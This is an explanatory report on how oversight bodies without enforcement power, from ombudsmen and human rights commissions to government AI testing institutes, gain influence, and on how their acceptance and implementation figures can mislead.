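# How oversight bodies without enforcement power gain influence over AI developers

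## What is an oversight body without enforcement power, and how is its influence measured?

An oversight body without enforcement power, or advisory body for short, is a public body that can investigate, test or recommend but cannot order a change, impose a fine or block a product. Ombudsmen are the most familiar example. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of these are also advisory bodies. They report their findings to AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and the developers decide how to respond.

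Unlike an oversight body without enforcement power, a regulator can legally penalize those who ignore it. In American aviation, separate agencies have these roles. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to turn those recommendations into rules that airlines must follow. Any influence the Board has depends on other people's decisions, which makes it hard to measure.

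### The main kinds of advisory body

An ombudsman investigates complaints from people who believe an organisation has treated them unfairly. Australia's national office, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, dates from 1977 and received 24,432 complaints in 2020–21, according to the Australian National Audit Office. It handles complaints about government agencies and some private companies, and 53% of the complaints it closed that year concerned industry.

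A human rights commission monitors whether a state respects people's rights. Powers vary by country, and some commissions can bring cases to court, but their inquiries usually end in recommendations to government. An accident investigator works out why a crash or other disaster happened, without assigning blame, and recommends ways to prevent another.

A government AI evaluator tests AI models, for example to see whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether its safeguards withstand attacks. Much of this work is pre-release testing, in which outsiders test a model before the public can use it.

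None of these bodies can compel change, but they differ in their power to investigate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman can do so formally under a 1976 Act of Parliament. A government AI evaluator usually sees only what a developer agrees to show it, so the developer can refuse access before testing as well as decline to act on the findings afterward.

### The British and American evaluators

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as the successor to its Frontier AI Taskforce. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

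In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. Departments appear to have been reorganised since, because the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which reported on AI safety in November, scrutinises a department of the same name. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British arrangements.

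The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI already had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). But UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill and has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In October 2026 the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). In December, however, the business secretary rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

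The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

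According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. None of its listed tasks gives it the power to demand a model or stop a release, and one is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

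The European Union's AI Office also tests models, but it is a regulator and can request information from developers and apply sanctions, according to the OECD-hosted essay *AI Safety Institutes*.

### From a finding to lower risk

Suppose an evaluator discovers that phrasing a request a certain way gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. This discovery is a finding, a conclusion about what is true, in this case that a safeguard fails. If the evaluator adds that the developer should retrain the filter, that is a recommendation. Acceptance comes when the developer says it will do so, and implementation when it has made the change and somebody has checked it. The intended result, which comes after implementation, is that fewer people can get the instructions.

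This chain can break at any step. The oversight body may have no finding because the developer withheld the model or the tests missed the fault. The British government conceded in UK AISI's founding paper that evaluations might not capture the full limits of a model's capabilities or assure anyone that its safeguards work.

An evaluator can also report a fault and leave the remedy to the developer, so there is no recommendation on record for the developer to accept or refuse. There may also be no other body that acts on the finding. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, argued in July 2026 that UK AISI's testing remained disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

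The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak* (2024) lists some of the reasons agencies gave for rejecting recommendations: another review was already under way, the agency disagreed with the ombudsman's interpretation of its policy, or the change needed new legislation. When agencies accept a recommendation, the usual problem is delay in implementing it. New procedures require consultation, new computer systems and retrained staff, which the ombudsman's office estimates can take well over a year.

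Oversight bodies measure the last link least, which is whether following a recommendation fixes the problem. An agency can do exactly what a recommendation required without fixing anything. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2024) allows for this in its grading guide, which has a "met the intention" grade, separate from "implemented", for action that achieves the intended result. The gap is wider for AI because a developer can close one route around a safeguard while users find another. The Ada Lovelace Institute has also warned that the British government lacks ways to measure whether its AI oversight works, as Horton (2026) reports in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*.

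An oversight body can sometimes influence an agency that rejects its findings. One Australian agency told the ombudsman that it did not accept that its internal instructions restricted its decision-makers' discretion, but in the same reply it promised to amend the instructions to make clear that they did not.

### The Australian figures

Few advisory bodies publish enough to show at which step their influence fails. The Commonwealth Ombudsman does, and its figures are worth examining closely because two headline numbers from the same report seem to contradict each other.

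Between 1 July 2021 and 31 October 2024, the office published 15 investigation reports on 11 agencies. They contained 75 recommendations, plus 13 "suggestions" for less serious matters. Agencies accepted 69 of the 75 recommendations (92%), accepted two more in principle and three in part, and refused one. Over the same period, the office assessed only 29% of the recommendations it was monitoring as "fully implemented or partially implemented".

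For two reasons, the figures don't show that agencies promise nine times in ten and deliver three times in ten.

The 92% and 29% figures have different bases. The 92% covers the 75 new recommendations. The 29% is 44 of 153 items, of which 87, including suggestions, came from the new investigations and 66 were left over from investigations that ended before July 2021.

More importantly, 29% is a minimum. The office classed 24% of the 153 as fully implemented and 5% as partly implemented. For 62% it was still assessing what the agency had done, and for 9% the agency's work was in progress, so the other 71% are mostly not failures. The true rate on the day could have been a good deal higher, but nobody outside the agencies could know.

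Older items were much more likely to have been implemented. Adding up the entries in the report's appendices gives 34 of the 66 older items as at least partly implemented, against 10 of the 87 newer ones. In an extreme case, the Australian Federal Police received eight recommendations in April 2021 on its use of telecommunications data. It had implemented none of them in June 2021 but all eight by October 2024.

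The office also reports a much more favourable figure for the reviews it had finished, with 36 of 44 recommendations fully implemented and the other eight partly implemented. This probably overstates compliance, because the office can keep a case open until there is progress to report. In 2018 it made six recommendations to the Department of Veterans' Affairs about the department's treatment of one veteran, "Mr A". Four had been implemented by the first review, and the office kept monitoring the other two until they were done, closing the file in March 2024. Meanwhile, of 12 accepted recommendations from August 2020 on equipment for disabled people, one had been implemented by mid-2021, seven had been partly implemented and four had not been implemented. Their status was the same in October 2024, when a new assessment was under way.

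The choice of base alone can move the result from poor to excellent:

| The 36 fully implemented recommendations as a share of | Result |
| --- | --- |
| all 153 items the office was monitoring | 24% |
| the 75 recommendations it made in the period | 48% |
| the 44 items it had finished assessing | 82% |

The middle row roughly follows the method of SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the European Union that rates public administrations. SIGMA's *Implementation of ombudsman recommendations (%)* indicator divides the number of recommendations that agencies fully implemented in a period by the number the ombudsman issued. SIGMA staff use interviews and other sources to check at least five recommendations that the ombudsman has declared implemented. Most ombudsmen's own figures lack such a check. But the implemented recommendations need not be among those counted as issued. In the Australian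 case, 27 of the 36 came from investigations that ended before the period began.

Wording can also shift a rate. An earlier count in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Implementation of Recommendations* found that agencies had fully or partly implemented 67 of 73 accepted recommendations from 2019 to 2021, again a rate of 92%, this time for implementation. Much of that rate depends on counting partial implementation, since the appendices to the 2024 report list 35 recommendations from those years as only partly implemented in mid-2021. The New South Wales Ombudsman reported for 2024–25 that agencies had accepted 98% of the recommendations "responded to", which leaves out any agency that never replied.

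### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

Even a perfectly counted acceptance rate would be weak evidence of influence, because the advisory body chooses what to recommend. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says it designs its recommendations to be reasonable and targeted, and notes that agencies are unlikely to accept unrealistic ones. This is sensible, but it can raise the acceptance rate without increasing the ombudsman's influence. If an office finds ten faults, recommends a remedy for each, and agencies accept six, its acceptance rate is 60%. If it correctly guesses which four they will refuse and leaves those out, its rate is 100%, but agencies make the same six changes. This effect may help explain why agencies accepted all 13 of the ombudsman's milder suggestions, though 13 is a small number.

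An implementation rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. The Australian recommendations covered record keeping and staff training as well as matters involving criminal law. One of the hardest, from a task force on abuse in the armed forces, called for the Department of Defence to give civilian police details of alleged offences even where a military court had recorded no conviction. The law did not expressly allow this, so the ombudsman suggested that the department seek to change it. The tables list that long effort as one partly implemented recommendation, which counts for less than a fully implemented recommendation to rewrite a letter would.

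The change might also have happened without the oversight body. In 2022 the ombudsman criticised how Australia Post handled compensation for items sent with its signature service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Australia Post later returned to its pre-pandemic practices, though not because of the ombudsman. This largely solved the problem, and the ombudsman's office accepted that its recommendations were no longer relevant. The same doubt always applies to AI developers, because they run their own safety tests and may already know about a fault when the government's testers report it.

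All of this makes the usual summaries of AI evaluators' work hard to interpret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri called UK AISI "highly effective", partly because it had identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That figure counts findings, the first link in the chain, but doesn't show how many of those vulnerabilities the developers fixed, or would have missed without the institute.

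Acceptance rates can also understate influence. An organisation that fixes a problem during an investigation, to avoid an embarrassing report, leaves no accepted recommendation to count. The rates could likewise understate the influence of advisory bodies that work mostly through private conversation, as AI evaluators often do.

### What better evidence looks like

The best evidence of an advisory body's influence would come from comparing the organisations or faults it addressed with similar ones it did not address. For instance, an ombudsman could choose at random which accepted recommendations get a public follow-up report, then check whether agencies implement those faster. Such an experiment is hard to defend for dangerous faults in AI models, because somebody would have to find a fault and keep quiet about it.

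A before-and-after comparison is easier to make, and it is most convincing when little had changed for a long time before the oversight body acted. In Western Australia, the committee that handles complaints about lawyers had indicated for more than a decade that it would introduce an electronic system for managing them. The state ombudsman then recommended that it do so by the end of the 2021–22 financial year, and the committee did so slightly early, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Western Australian Ombudsman reports on the Legal Services and Complaints Committee's progress*. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation after such a long delay, but this is a single case, and the account comes from the ombudsman, who takes credit for the change.

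When an organisation acts on a recommendation it first refused, that can be even stronger evidence of influence, because the refusal shows what it preferred to do when left alone. In 2018 the Commonwealth Ombudsman made ten recommendations to two departments about delays in clearing sea cargo, and they accepted five. The Department of Home Affairs later sent evidence on two of the other five, and the Ombudsman's office graded both as partly implemented. The record doesn't show whether the ombudsman's persistence, the published report, a new minister or something else changed the department's mind.

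Comparing developers that allow pre-release testing with those that don't is an unreliable way to measure the influence of government AI evaluators. Access is voluntary, so the companies that grant it are likely to be the ones most willing to fix what the testers find. Tracking a specific fault avoids much of this problem. The evidence is a dated report of the fault to the developer, a change aimed at that fault soon afterwards, and a second test by the same evaluator to see whether the fault is gone.

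## Why do public bodies usually follow ombudsmen who cannot compel them?

British ombudsmen report that public bodies do almost everything they recommend. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints about UK government departments and the National Health Service (NHS) in England, puts its compliance rate above 99%. As the Australian figures showed, such a rate depends heavily on what the office counts. Still, hospitals rarely ignore the PHSO, even though they would face no fine for doing so.

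### From complaint to special report

A complainant first goes to the organisation itself. If that fails, they can turn to the PHSO, normally while the problem is less than 12 months old. A complaint about a government department must also come through a member of Parliament (MP).

Once the PHSO opens an investigation, it can compel evidence, though it cannot compel a remedy. For complaints about government departments, the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967 gives it the same powers as the High Court to summon witnesses and demand documents, and a court can punish anyone who obstructs the ombudsman.

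Investigators then share their provisional views, and both sides can dispute the facts or the reasoning before the report becomes final. The ombudsman can uphold a complaint about a department only after finding that the department handled the matter badly, which the law calls maladministration, and that this caused the complainant an injustice. The recommendations address both, and might include an apology, a payment and a change of procedure to prevent a repeat.

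Rebecca Hilsenrath, the PHSO's chief executive, told MPs in March 2026 that her office goes back to an organisation after six months to ask whether it has done what it said it would (transcript in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO*, 2026). The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, a separate body that covers English councils and care providers, also follows up. Its *Compliance Manual* (2025) provides for staff to collect evidence of compliance after the final decision and for the office to publish the results every year.

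If an organisation still refuses, the PHSO can lay a special report before Parliament stating that an injustice has not been remedied. MPs can then question the organisation in committee, but they don't have to act. In Malta, a refusal goes to the prime minister first and then to parliament, as the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Can a public body refuse to give reasons* (2026) explains.

Special reports are rare. The PHSO has laid about a dozen in ten years, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Karl Banister, Deputy PHSO Ombudsman on the Special Reports* (2026). The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO), which has a similar power, was created in 2002 and had not needed to make one by March 2021, according to its *Will the Ombudsman's recommendations be accepted?* (2021).

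Two of the PHSO's special reports concerned the Charity Commission, a regulator that had mishandled safeguarding complaints from two people, "Miss A" and "Mr U". The Commission reviewed its own handling in November 2024, but the PHSO decided the reviews had not put things right. The Commission then went to court, lost in March 2026 and agreed to appoint an independent reviewer. Because of the court defeat, it's hard to know how much the special reports contributed to that decision.

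### What the compliance figures count

Ombudsmen usually call implementation "compliance". The English local government ombudsman also reports a compliance rate of 99%, for complaints about adult social care in 2024–25. It upheld 776 of the 907 such complaints it investigated that year, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2025).

Compliance rates are much lower when an office counts only changes made on time. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) says that public bodies completed 69% of the recommendations due in 2025–26 on time. *The response from Scottish health boards to complaint investigations* (McBurnie, Williams and Coulter-Smith, 2023) reports that Scottish health bodies completed 49% of recommendations by the first deadline in 2020–21 but 91% within three months of it, so most of those that missed the deadline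 were completed late. It is unclear what happened to the remaining 9%, because the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman published no figures on non-compliance.

The English figures also cover only a small share of complaints, because a complaint that the office turns away produces no recommendation for a public body to refuse. Campaigners critical of the PHSO point out that only 722 cases received a detailed investigation in 2024–25, under 2% of the office's complaint decisions that year, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

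More importantly, the organisations help write the recommendations. Paula Sussex, the ombudsman, told the committee that there is "a lot of back and forth" with NHS trusts before the two sides agree on what to do. Hilsenrath went further and called the typical recommendation "generally driven by the organisation itself". The PHSO asks what the organisation will do to prevent a repeat, then checks whether it did that. The 99% rate therefore mostly shows that organisations keep promises they helped to write. This has some value, because plenty of organisations break such promises, but it is weak evidence that the PHSO gets them to do things they would rather not do.

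The PHSO wants to measure whether a change improved the service, but Hilsenrath conceded that it can't do this yet. In October 2025 the Cabinet Office told MPs that it didn't centrally track the PHSO's recommendations (Parallel Parliament, *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, 2025).

### Cooperation and fear

Ombudsmen tend to credit the quality of their work. Banister attributes the PHSO's high compliance to "the care we put into the investigative process". Several academics have similarly argued that good investigations give an ombudsman moral authority, which organisations respect without being threatened.

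Marc Hertogh, a Dutch legal scholar, put more weight on the working relationship. In a 2001 study he distinguished coercive control, where an oversight body forces its decision on an agency, from cooperative control, where the two reach an outcome by consultation. Dutch courts were his model of coercive control, while the Netherlands' National Ombudsman mostly worked cooperatively. Its staff discussed cases and recommendations with the agency, and agencies welcomed this because they could make sure the recommendations were possible to carry out.

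Hertogh argues that discussion during the investigation matters because it gives the ombudsman a chance to deal early with problems that could prevent a decision from leading to change. An agency has to understand the decision, work out what it means for existing policy, and choose how to react. Change can fail at each of these points, because the decision is unclear, because it clashes with a policy the agency is attached to, or because staff become defensive.

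The PHSO describes itself as a cooperative ombudsman. The hospitals' account would be useful too, because the main British study of this question found that the two sides described the same relationship very differently.

McBurnie and colleagues interviewed seven SPSO staff in 2017, along with 22 people at three of the health boards that run the NHS in Scotland. The SPSO staff described a new, more collaborative approach that left boards to decide how to fix a fault. Most board interviewees saw little sign of it. They heard almost nothing during an investigation and felt unable to challenge the ombudsman's medical advice. One recalled that when her board challenged a decision, the ombudsman "chastised" it.

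All three of Hertogh's barriers were present. Six interviewees independently called recommendations "woolly". Clinicians disputed the medical judgements behind some findings, and several interviewees had seen colleagues become defensive. McBurnie and colleagues thought words like "failings" and "unreasonable" in the SPSO's reports made this worse.

The boards complied anyway. The researchers concluded that the main reason was "capitulation", a term from research on regulation for doing what an overseer wants without necessarily understanding or agreeing with it. Interviewees talked about reputational risk and the danger of appearing on the front page of a Scottish tabloid. One said colleagues spoke of the ombudsman as if it were "the grim reaper".

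Capitulation was not universal, and many interviewees also showed what the researchers called commitment, meaning that they valued an independent review and thought their board should learn from it. An earlier study of hospital complaint managers in two Australian states found commitment and some resistance, but no capitulation.

The absence of special reports in Scotland fits the idea that boards fear them, since a threat can work without being carried out. But it fits equally well with the recommendations being too modest to be worth refusing. The interviews also support this second explanation, because board staff described most of the resulting changes as small and some called them box-ticking.

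Bodies that comply out of fear may learn little. SPSO staff worried that they kept "making the same recommendation to the same body about the same thing". McBurnie and colleagues suggest that boards made symbolic changes to satisfy the ombudsman while altering as little as possible. That's plausible, though a large health board treats so many patients that similar faults could recur on different wards even if each ward learned from its own mistakes. The researchers didn't measure whether care improved. Their sample included only one doctor, and the SPSO had a fairly new head at the time, so its relationship with boards may have changed since.

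In England, Hilsenrath told MPs that the organisations the PHSO investigates rate it more highly than complainants do. But one of the organisations' concerns is how the PHSO handles disagreement over whether there was maladministration, which is close to the Scottish boards' objection.

If public bodies follow ombudsmen largely because they fear exposure, a similar body could have less influence over a private company. A health board's managers work in a public service that answers to ministers and a parliament, and a critical report can damage their careers. An AI developer also has a reputation to protect, but mainly with customers, investors and prospective staff, who may not care about the same things as ministers and a parliament.

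### When ministers make the decision

In *The impact of supreme audit institutions and ombudsmen* (2019), Wouter van Acker and Geert Bouckaert compared 14 cases from Belgium and the Netherlands to test whether the quality of the process explains which recommendations public bodies implement. Factors such as trust, media attention, the role of parliament and whether the organisation regarded its overseer as an expert mattered less than earlier research had suggested. Politics seemed to matter much more, including whether a recommendation fitted the governing coalition's agreement and whether politicians were trying to save face.

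Only four of the 14 cases involved an ombudsman, and all four were Belgian. The rest, including every Dutch case, concerned national audit offices, which examine how governments spend money. The study therefore can't overturn Hertogh's findings about the Dutch ombudsman.

The Scottish and Belgian findings also conflict less than they seem to. A health board has no coalition agreement to defend, and ministers have little reason to protect it from an embarrassing report, so it makes sense that its managers would worry about exposure. A minister may worry less about exposure than about the effect of a recommendation on the government's budget.

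### The women's state pension age case

The best-known refusal to follow the PHSO came from ministers, in a case about women's state pension age. From the 1940s, British women could draw a state pension at 60 and men at 65. A 1995 law raised the women's age to 65 in stages from 2010, and a 2011 law sped this up and raised the age to 66 for everyone by October 2020. The Department for Work and Pensions did not start writing to the affected women, born in the 1950s, until April 2009. Many complained that they had found out too late to plan.

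The PHSO started investigating in 2018, using six complainants as a sample, and finished in March 2024. According to *Government's new decision* (UK Government, 2026), it found that the department's communication had been good enough until 2004. But in August 2005 officials took too little account of research on the need for individually tailored information, and they then took until December 2007 to act on a November 2006 proposal to write to the women. These failures delayed the letters by 28 months.

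The PHSO could not consider losses caused by the change in the law itself. It found that the delay had deprived the six women of opportunities to make informed decisions and of some sense of control over their finances, but had caused no direct financial loss. It proposed £1,000 to £2,950 for each of them and a remedy for other women who had suffered injustice from the same delay. The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI, 2026) says the ombudsman asked MPs to make sure the government paid.

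In December 2024 the government accepted that maladministration had occurred and apologised, but refused to pay. Hilsenrath, then acting as ombudsman, called the apology "very significant" in PHSO's *Statement on the Government’s response to our DWP investigation* and looked forward to an action plan to prevent a repeat.

WASPI challenged the refusal in court. During the case, a 2007 research report emerged that officials had not shown to the minister, and in November 2025 the new work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, agreed to reconsider the decision. The two sides settled the lawsuit on 2 December. On 22 January 2026, McFadden received a letter from MPs, with 102 signatures, welcoming the chance to reconsider. TheyWorkForYou's *WASPI compensation* (2026) reproduces the letter. McFadden again refused to pay compensation a week after receiving it.

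Sussex wrote to MPs in February that her office "does not have powers to compel the Government", as quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). She left it to Parliament to decide whether ministers had done enough. She was disappointed that the department had not spoken to her office before announcing its decision.

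WASPI says it went back to court within three months of the second refusal. Croucher (2026) reported the new challenge in May in *Bindmans Leads New Judicial Review On WASPI Claim*. In *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026), WASPI acknowledges that even a win would only make the government reconsider, because the court can't order compensation.

In June, Andy Burnham, who became prime minister soon afterwards, told activists that the women deserved "some recompense", and a political settlement briefly seemed possible instead. *Burnham rows back on £10bn Waspi women offer* (Alencar, 2026) put the cost of the offer at £10 billion. The day after his remark, Burnham said he accepted that the final decision had been made, according to *Andy Burnham clarifies stance on Waspi compensation* (Professional Pensions, 2026).

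In August, Professional Pensions' *Prime minister and chancellor urged to meet for talks on Waspi compensation* (2026) reported that campaigners had asked the prime minister for talks once he was in office. In October, his government referred MPs back to the January refusal in a written answer, UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026). The lawsuit was still running that month, and the department expected to spend about £120,000 plus tax on it, according to UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026). On 1 December, a minister told UK Parliament that no meetings with campaign groups were planned.

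### How much did the cost matter?

Paying the six sample complainants at the top of the proposed range would have cost £17,700. The government refused even that, saying there would be no scheme for anyone else. The recommendation was expensive because so many other women could claim the same. Campaigners put the number affected at 3.6 million, and the government said a flat-rate scheme could cost up to £10.3 billion, according to Peachey and Moreau in *Ministers reject Waspi calls for compensation after rethink*.

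Ministers had other arguments, some of them reasonable. The PHSO itself had said that some of the women already knew their pension age and that others could not have acted differently. The UK Government added evidence that people often ignore letters about pensions. When it sent out pension forecasts between 2004 and 2006, 59% of women in their fifties and 30% of people in their forties read at least some of the mailing. From this it very roughly estimated that 45% of the women in question would have read an earlier letter.

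But 45% of 3.6 million is about 1.6 million people. Many of them would have learned nothing new, so the figure doesn't measure how many women suffered an injustice. Still, it suggests that the readership argument supports a smaller scheme better than no scheme. WASPI also objects that the government overlooked women's loss of control over their own affairs, which the PHSO treated as an injustice in itself.

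The government replied that a smaller scheme wouldn't work, because nobody can now establish what each woman knew 20 years ago, and that a flat payment would go largely to women who had lost nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether ministers gave more weight to the expense or to the real problem of identifying who deserved the money. A cheaper remedy with the same problem might have fared better.

The case is evidence against the view that careful investigation is enough to secure compliance. WASPI describes it as the PHSO's longest-running investigation, yet the government refused to pay compensation, while hospitals routinely comply after much shorter investigations. Hilsenrath called the dispute an outlier beside the 99% compliance rate. She is right by number of cases, but the rate doesn't reflect the billions at stake in this one.

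The special report is also a weaker threat against ministers than against a health board, because it relies on Parliament to act, and the government usually has a majority there. WASPI said it went to court because that majority made campaigning alone very unlikely to achieve much in the short term.

For AI evaluators, the closest equivalent to recommending the pension payments would be advising a developer to delay or withdraw a profitable model. Public bodies usually follow an ombudsman's smaller recommendations, but that gives little reason to expect a developer to follow this advice.

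Cost explains only part of what happened in the pension case. The action plan was a promise to communicate better in future, which should have been cheap by comparison. In January 2026 the department was still saying that it would publish one, building on work begun in 2025. In March, two years after the final report, Sussex told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that work on the plan with her office had not started. She said the PHSO would need "sustained senior engagement" from the department to get it done.

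## What makes a human rights commission effective?

The pension case showed how little an ombudsman can do once ministers refuse. Human rights commissions run into this problem more often, because they mainly criticize governments, which usually also write the commissions' founding laws, choose their leaders and set their budgets. Much of the research on commissions is about whether a well-written founding law can make up for this.

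Researchers use the broader term "national human rights institution" to cover two kinds of office. In *Interrogating Form and Function*, Linos and Pegram (2015) describe the first as a council of several members that mainly advises, and the second as a human rights ombudsman with a single head, stronger powers to investigate and a focus on individual complaints. The UN's standards apply to both, so Peru's ombudsman counts as a commission for this purpose. These institutions grew in number from 21 in 1991 to about 120 in 2015.

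### The Paris Principles

The Paris Principles, which date from 1991 and which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993, set minimum standards for human rights commissions. According to a United Nations report, a commission needs a broad mandate to promote and protect all human rights. A constitution or statute must set out that mandate, affirm the commission's independence and specify its composition. The Principles also call for adequate funding, free of financial control that might affect independence, though Linos and Pegram found little guidance in them on how much is adequate. A commission can meet the standards without any power to compel, and it doesn't have to handle individual complaints.

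Commissions grade each other through their worldwide network, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI). The commission under review submits documents to GANHRI's Subcommittee on Accreditation, for which the UN human rights office acts as secretariat, and campaign groups can also send evidence. The subcommittee then recommends an A for full compliance with the Principles or a B for partial compliance. Commissions can challenge a recommendation, which, according to an earlier United Nations report, has made the reviews fairer.

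Full reviews happen about every five years. The subcommittee can open a special review sooner if it thinks a commission's circumstances have changed, according to a more recent United Nations report. In *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?*, Jensen (2018) counted 78 commissions with an A rating out of about 121.

### What a grade is worth

*What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram, 2017) explains that a commission with an A grade can speak in the UN Human Rights Council. Losing the grade harms the state's image, according to *When the guarantor fails*, Mundo's comment for the Due Process of Law Foundation, an advocacy group. The grade therefore gives a commission some protection from its own government, since ministers who underfund it or fill it with loyalists risk embarrassment abroad.

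Malaysia's commission, Suhakam, has tried to use this. In April 2015 its chief warned that losing its A rating would embarrass the country globally. By 10 November the government had drastically cut Suhakam's budget, and by 16 November it had agreed to review the cut, according to press reports that Linos and Pegram cite. The warning didn't prevent the cut, but it may have helped bring about the review.

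The protection also depends on the graders' willingness to lower a grade. They have done so several times, including in Sri Lanka in 2007 and Thailand in 2014, but it can take years. In April 2025 the subcommittee recommended downgrading India's commission from A to B, after deferring a decision in 2023 and 2024. The Indian commission challenged the recommendation, with support from its counterparts in Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe. That December, a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2025) was still urging GANHRI's bureau to uphold it.

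Some commissions keep an A grade that campaigners think they don't deserve. Egypt's council called its renewed A a sign of confidence in its independence, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt’s National Council for Human Rights retains top UN accreditation status* (2025). Within three months, a group of human rights organisations publicly questioned the grade in the Egyptian Human Rights Forum's *Civil Society Organizations Question GANHRI’s Continued "A Status" Accreditation* (2026).

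### Do formal safeguards make commissions effective?

A formal safeguard is a rule that protects a commission's independence or gives it a power it needs. Typical safeguards cover how members are appointed, how long they serve, who can remove them and whether the government can give them instructions. Linos and Pegram (2016) compiled data on 22 safeguards in 107 countries, and used the same data the following year to study which commissions are effective.

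In their 2017 article, Linos and Pegram assessed effectiveness using the accreditation grades and the subcommittee's reports. They accounted for other factors that might explain a good result, including a country's level of democracy, income, trade and armed conflicts. They also studied Peru, Chile, Malaysia and the Philippines closely.

They concluded that formal safeguards contribute greatly to a commission's effectiveness, even in authoritarian countries and countries in transition. The pattern was similar when they changed the cutoff for counting a state as a democracy. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful.

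The Philippine case suggests that a commission may not produce annual reports if no rule requires them. A commissioner told Pegram in 2016 that there was no formal requirement to submit a report. When Pegram asked for the annual reports, he was told, "Maybe we have a summary, but not annual reports."

Grades are an imperfect measure of effectiveness because the subcommittee bases them partly on a commission's founding law. Commissions with better laws will tend to get better grades even if they achieve no more, which probably makes the link between design and effectiveness look stronger than it is. The subcommittee also considers what a commission does. In 2015 it judged the Palestinian commission effective despite its concern that the commission lacked a basis in primary legislation.

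Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez avoided this problem in a 2013 study by looking at human rights themselves from 1981 to 2004. They found that commissions improved physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture, but had no clear association with civil and political rights. Stronger commissions did no better than weaker ones.

Jensen (2018), in *Lessons from Research on National Human Rights Institutions*, calls this last result "at best counterintuitive". He also objects that Cole and Ramirez included classical ombudsmen, who often have little or no human rights mandate. The second objection is stronger, because including such offices could hide a real effect of design. But Jensen is not neutral, because he works for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which is Denmark's commission.

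The two studies may not contradict each other. Good rules could help a commission investigate properly and speak freely, and so earn a good grade, even if the government kept ignoring its recommendations.

There is some evidence that merely having a commission helps. In a 2017 study that Jensen also reviews, Ryan Welch analysed 153 countries from 1981 to 2007 and found that torture decreased when a state had both ratified the UN Convention against Torture and set up a commission. Welch attributes this to commissions supplying information about what the state is doing. If so, a commission's findings would be valuable even where the government rejects its recommendations. The result doesn't show which kind of commission works best.

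### How complaints helped Peru's ombudsman

Peru's first ombudsman took office in 1996, under the increasingly authoritarian government of President Alberto Fujimori. The office handled 16,478 cases in 1997 and 130,616 in 2016. Jensen attributes the growth to the office having proved its worth. Some of the growth could instead be due to easier access or more problems to complain about, because the caseload includes everyone who asks for help, whether or not they get it.

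Linos and Pegram argue that handling complaints helps a commission build broad support. Most people never read a report on constitutional rights, but many have trouble with a public office at some point. Someone who gets help with a lost document or an unpaid benefit has a reason to value the ombudsman, and so do their relatives. In a December 2016 poll they cite, the ombudsman had an approval rating of 52%, against 18% for the judiciary. A government that wants to close such an office or cut its funding risks opposition from far more people than the activists who follow human rights policy.

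Complaints are also evidence of wider problems. One complaint about a refused request may be due to a careless clerk, but hundreds of similar ones from different towns suggest that the rule itself is at fault. The Peruvian office searched its cases for such faults and then pressed for wider changes. In 1999, for example, it urged the national tax agency to cooperate in court cases over family maintenance, where judges need to know what a parent earns and the agency is an obvious source.

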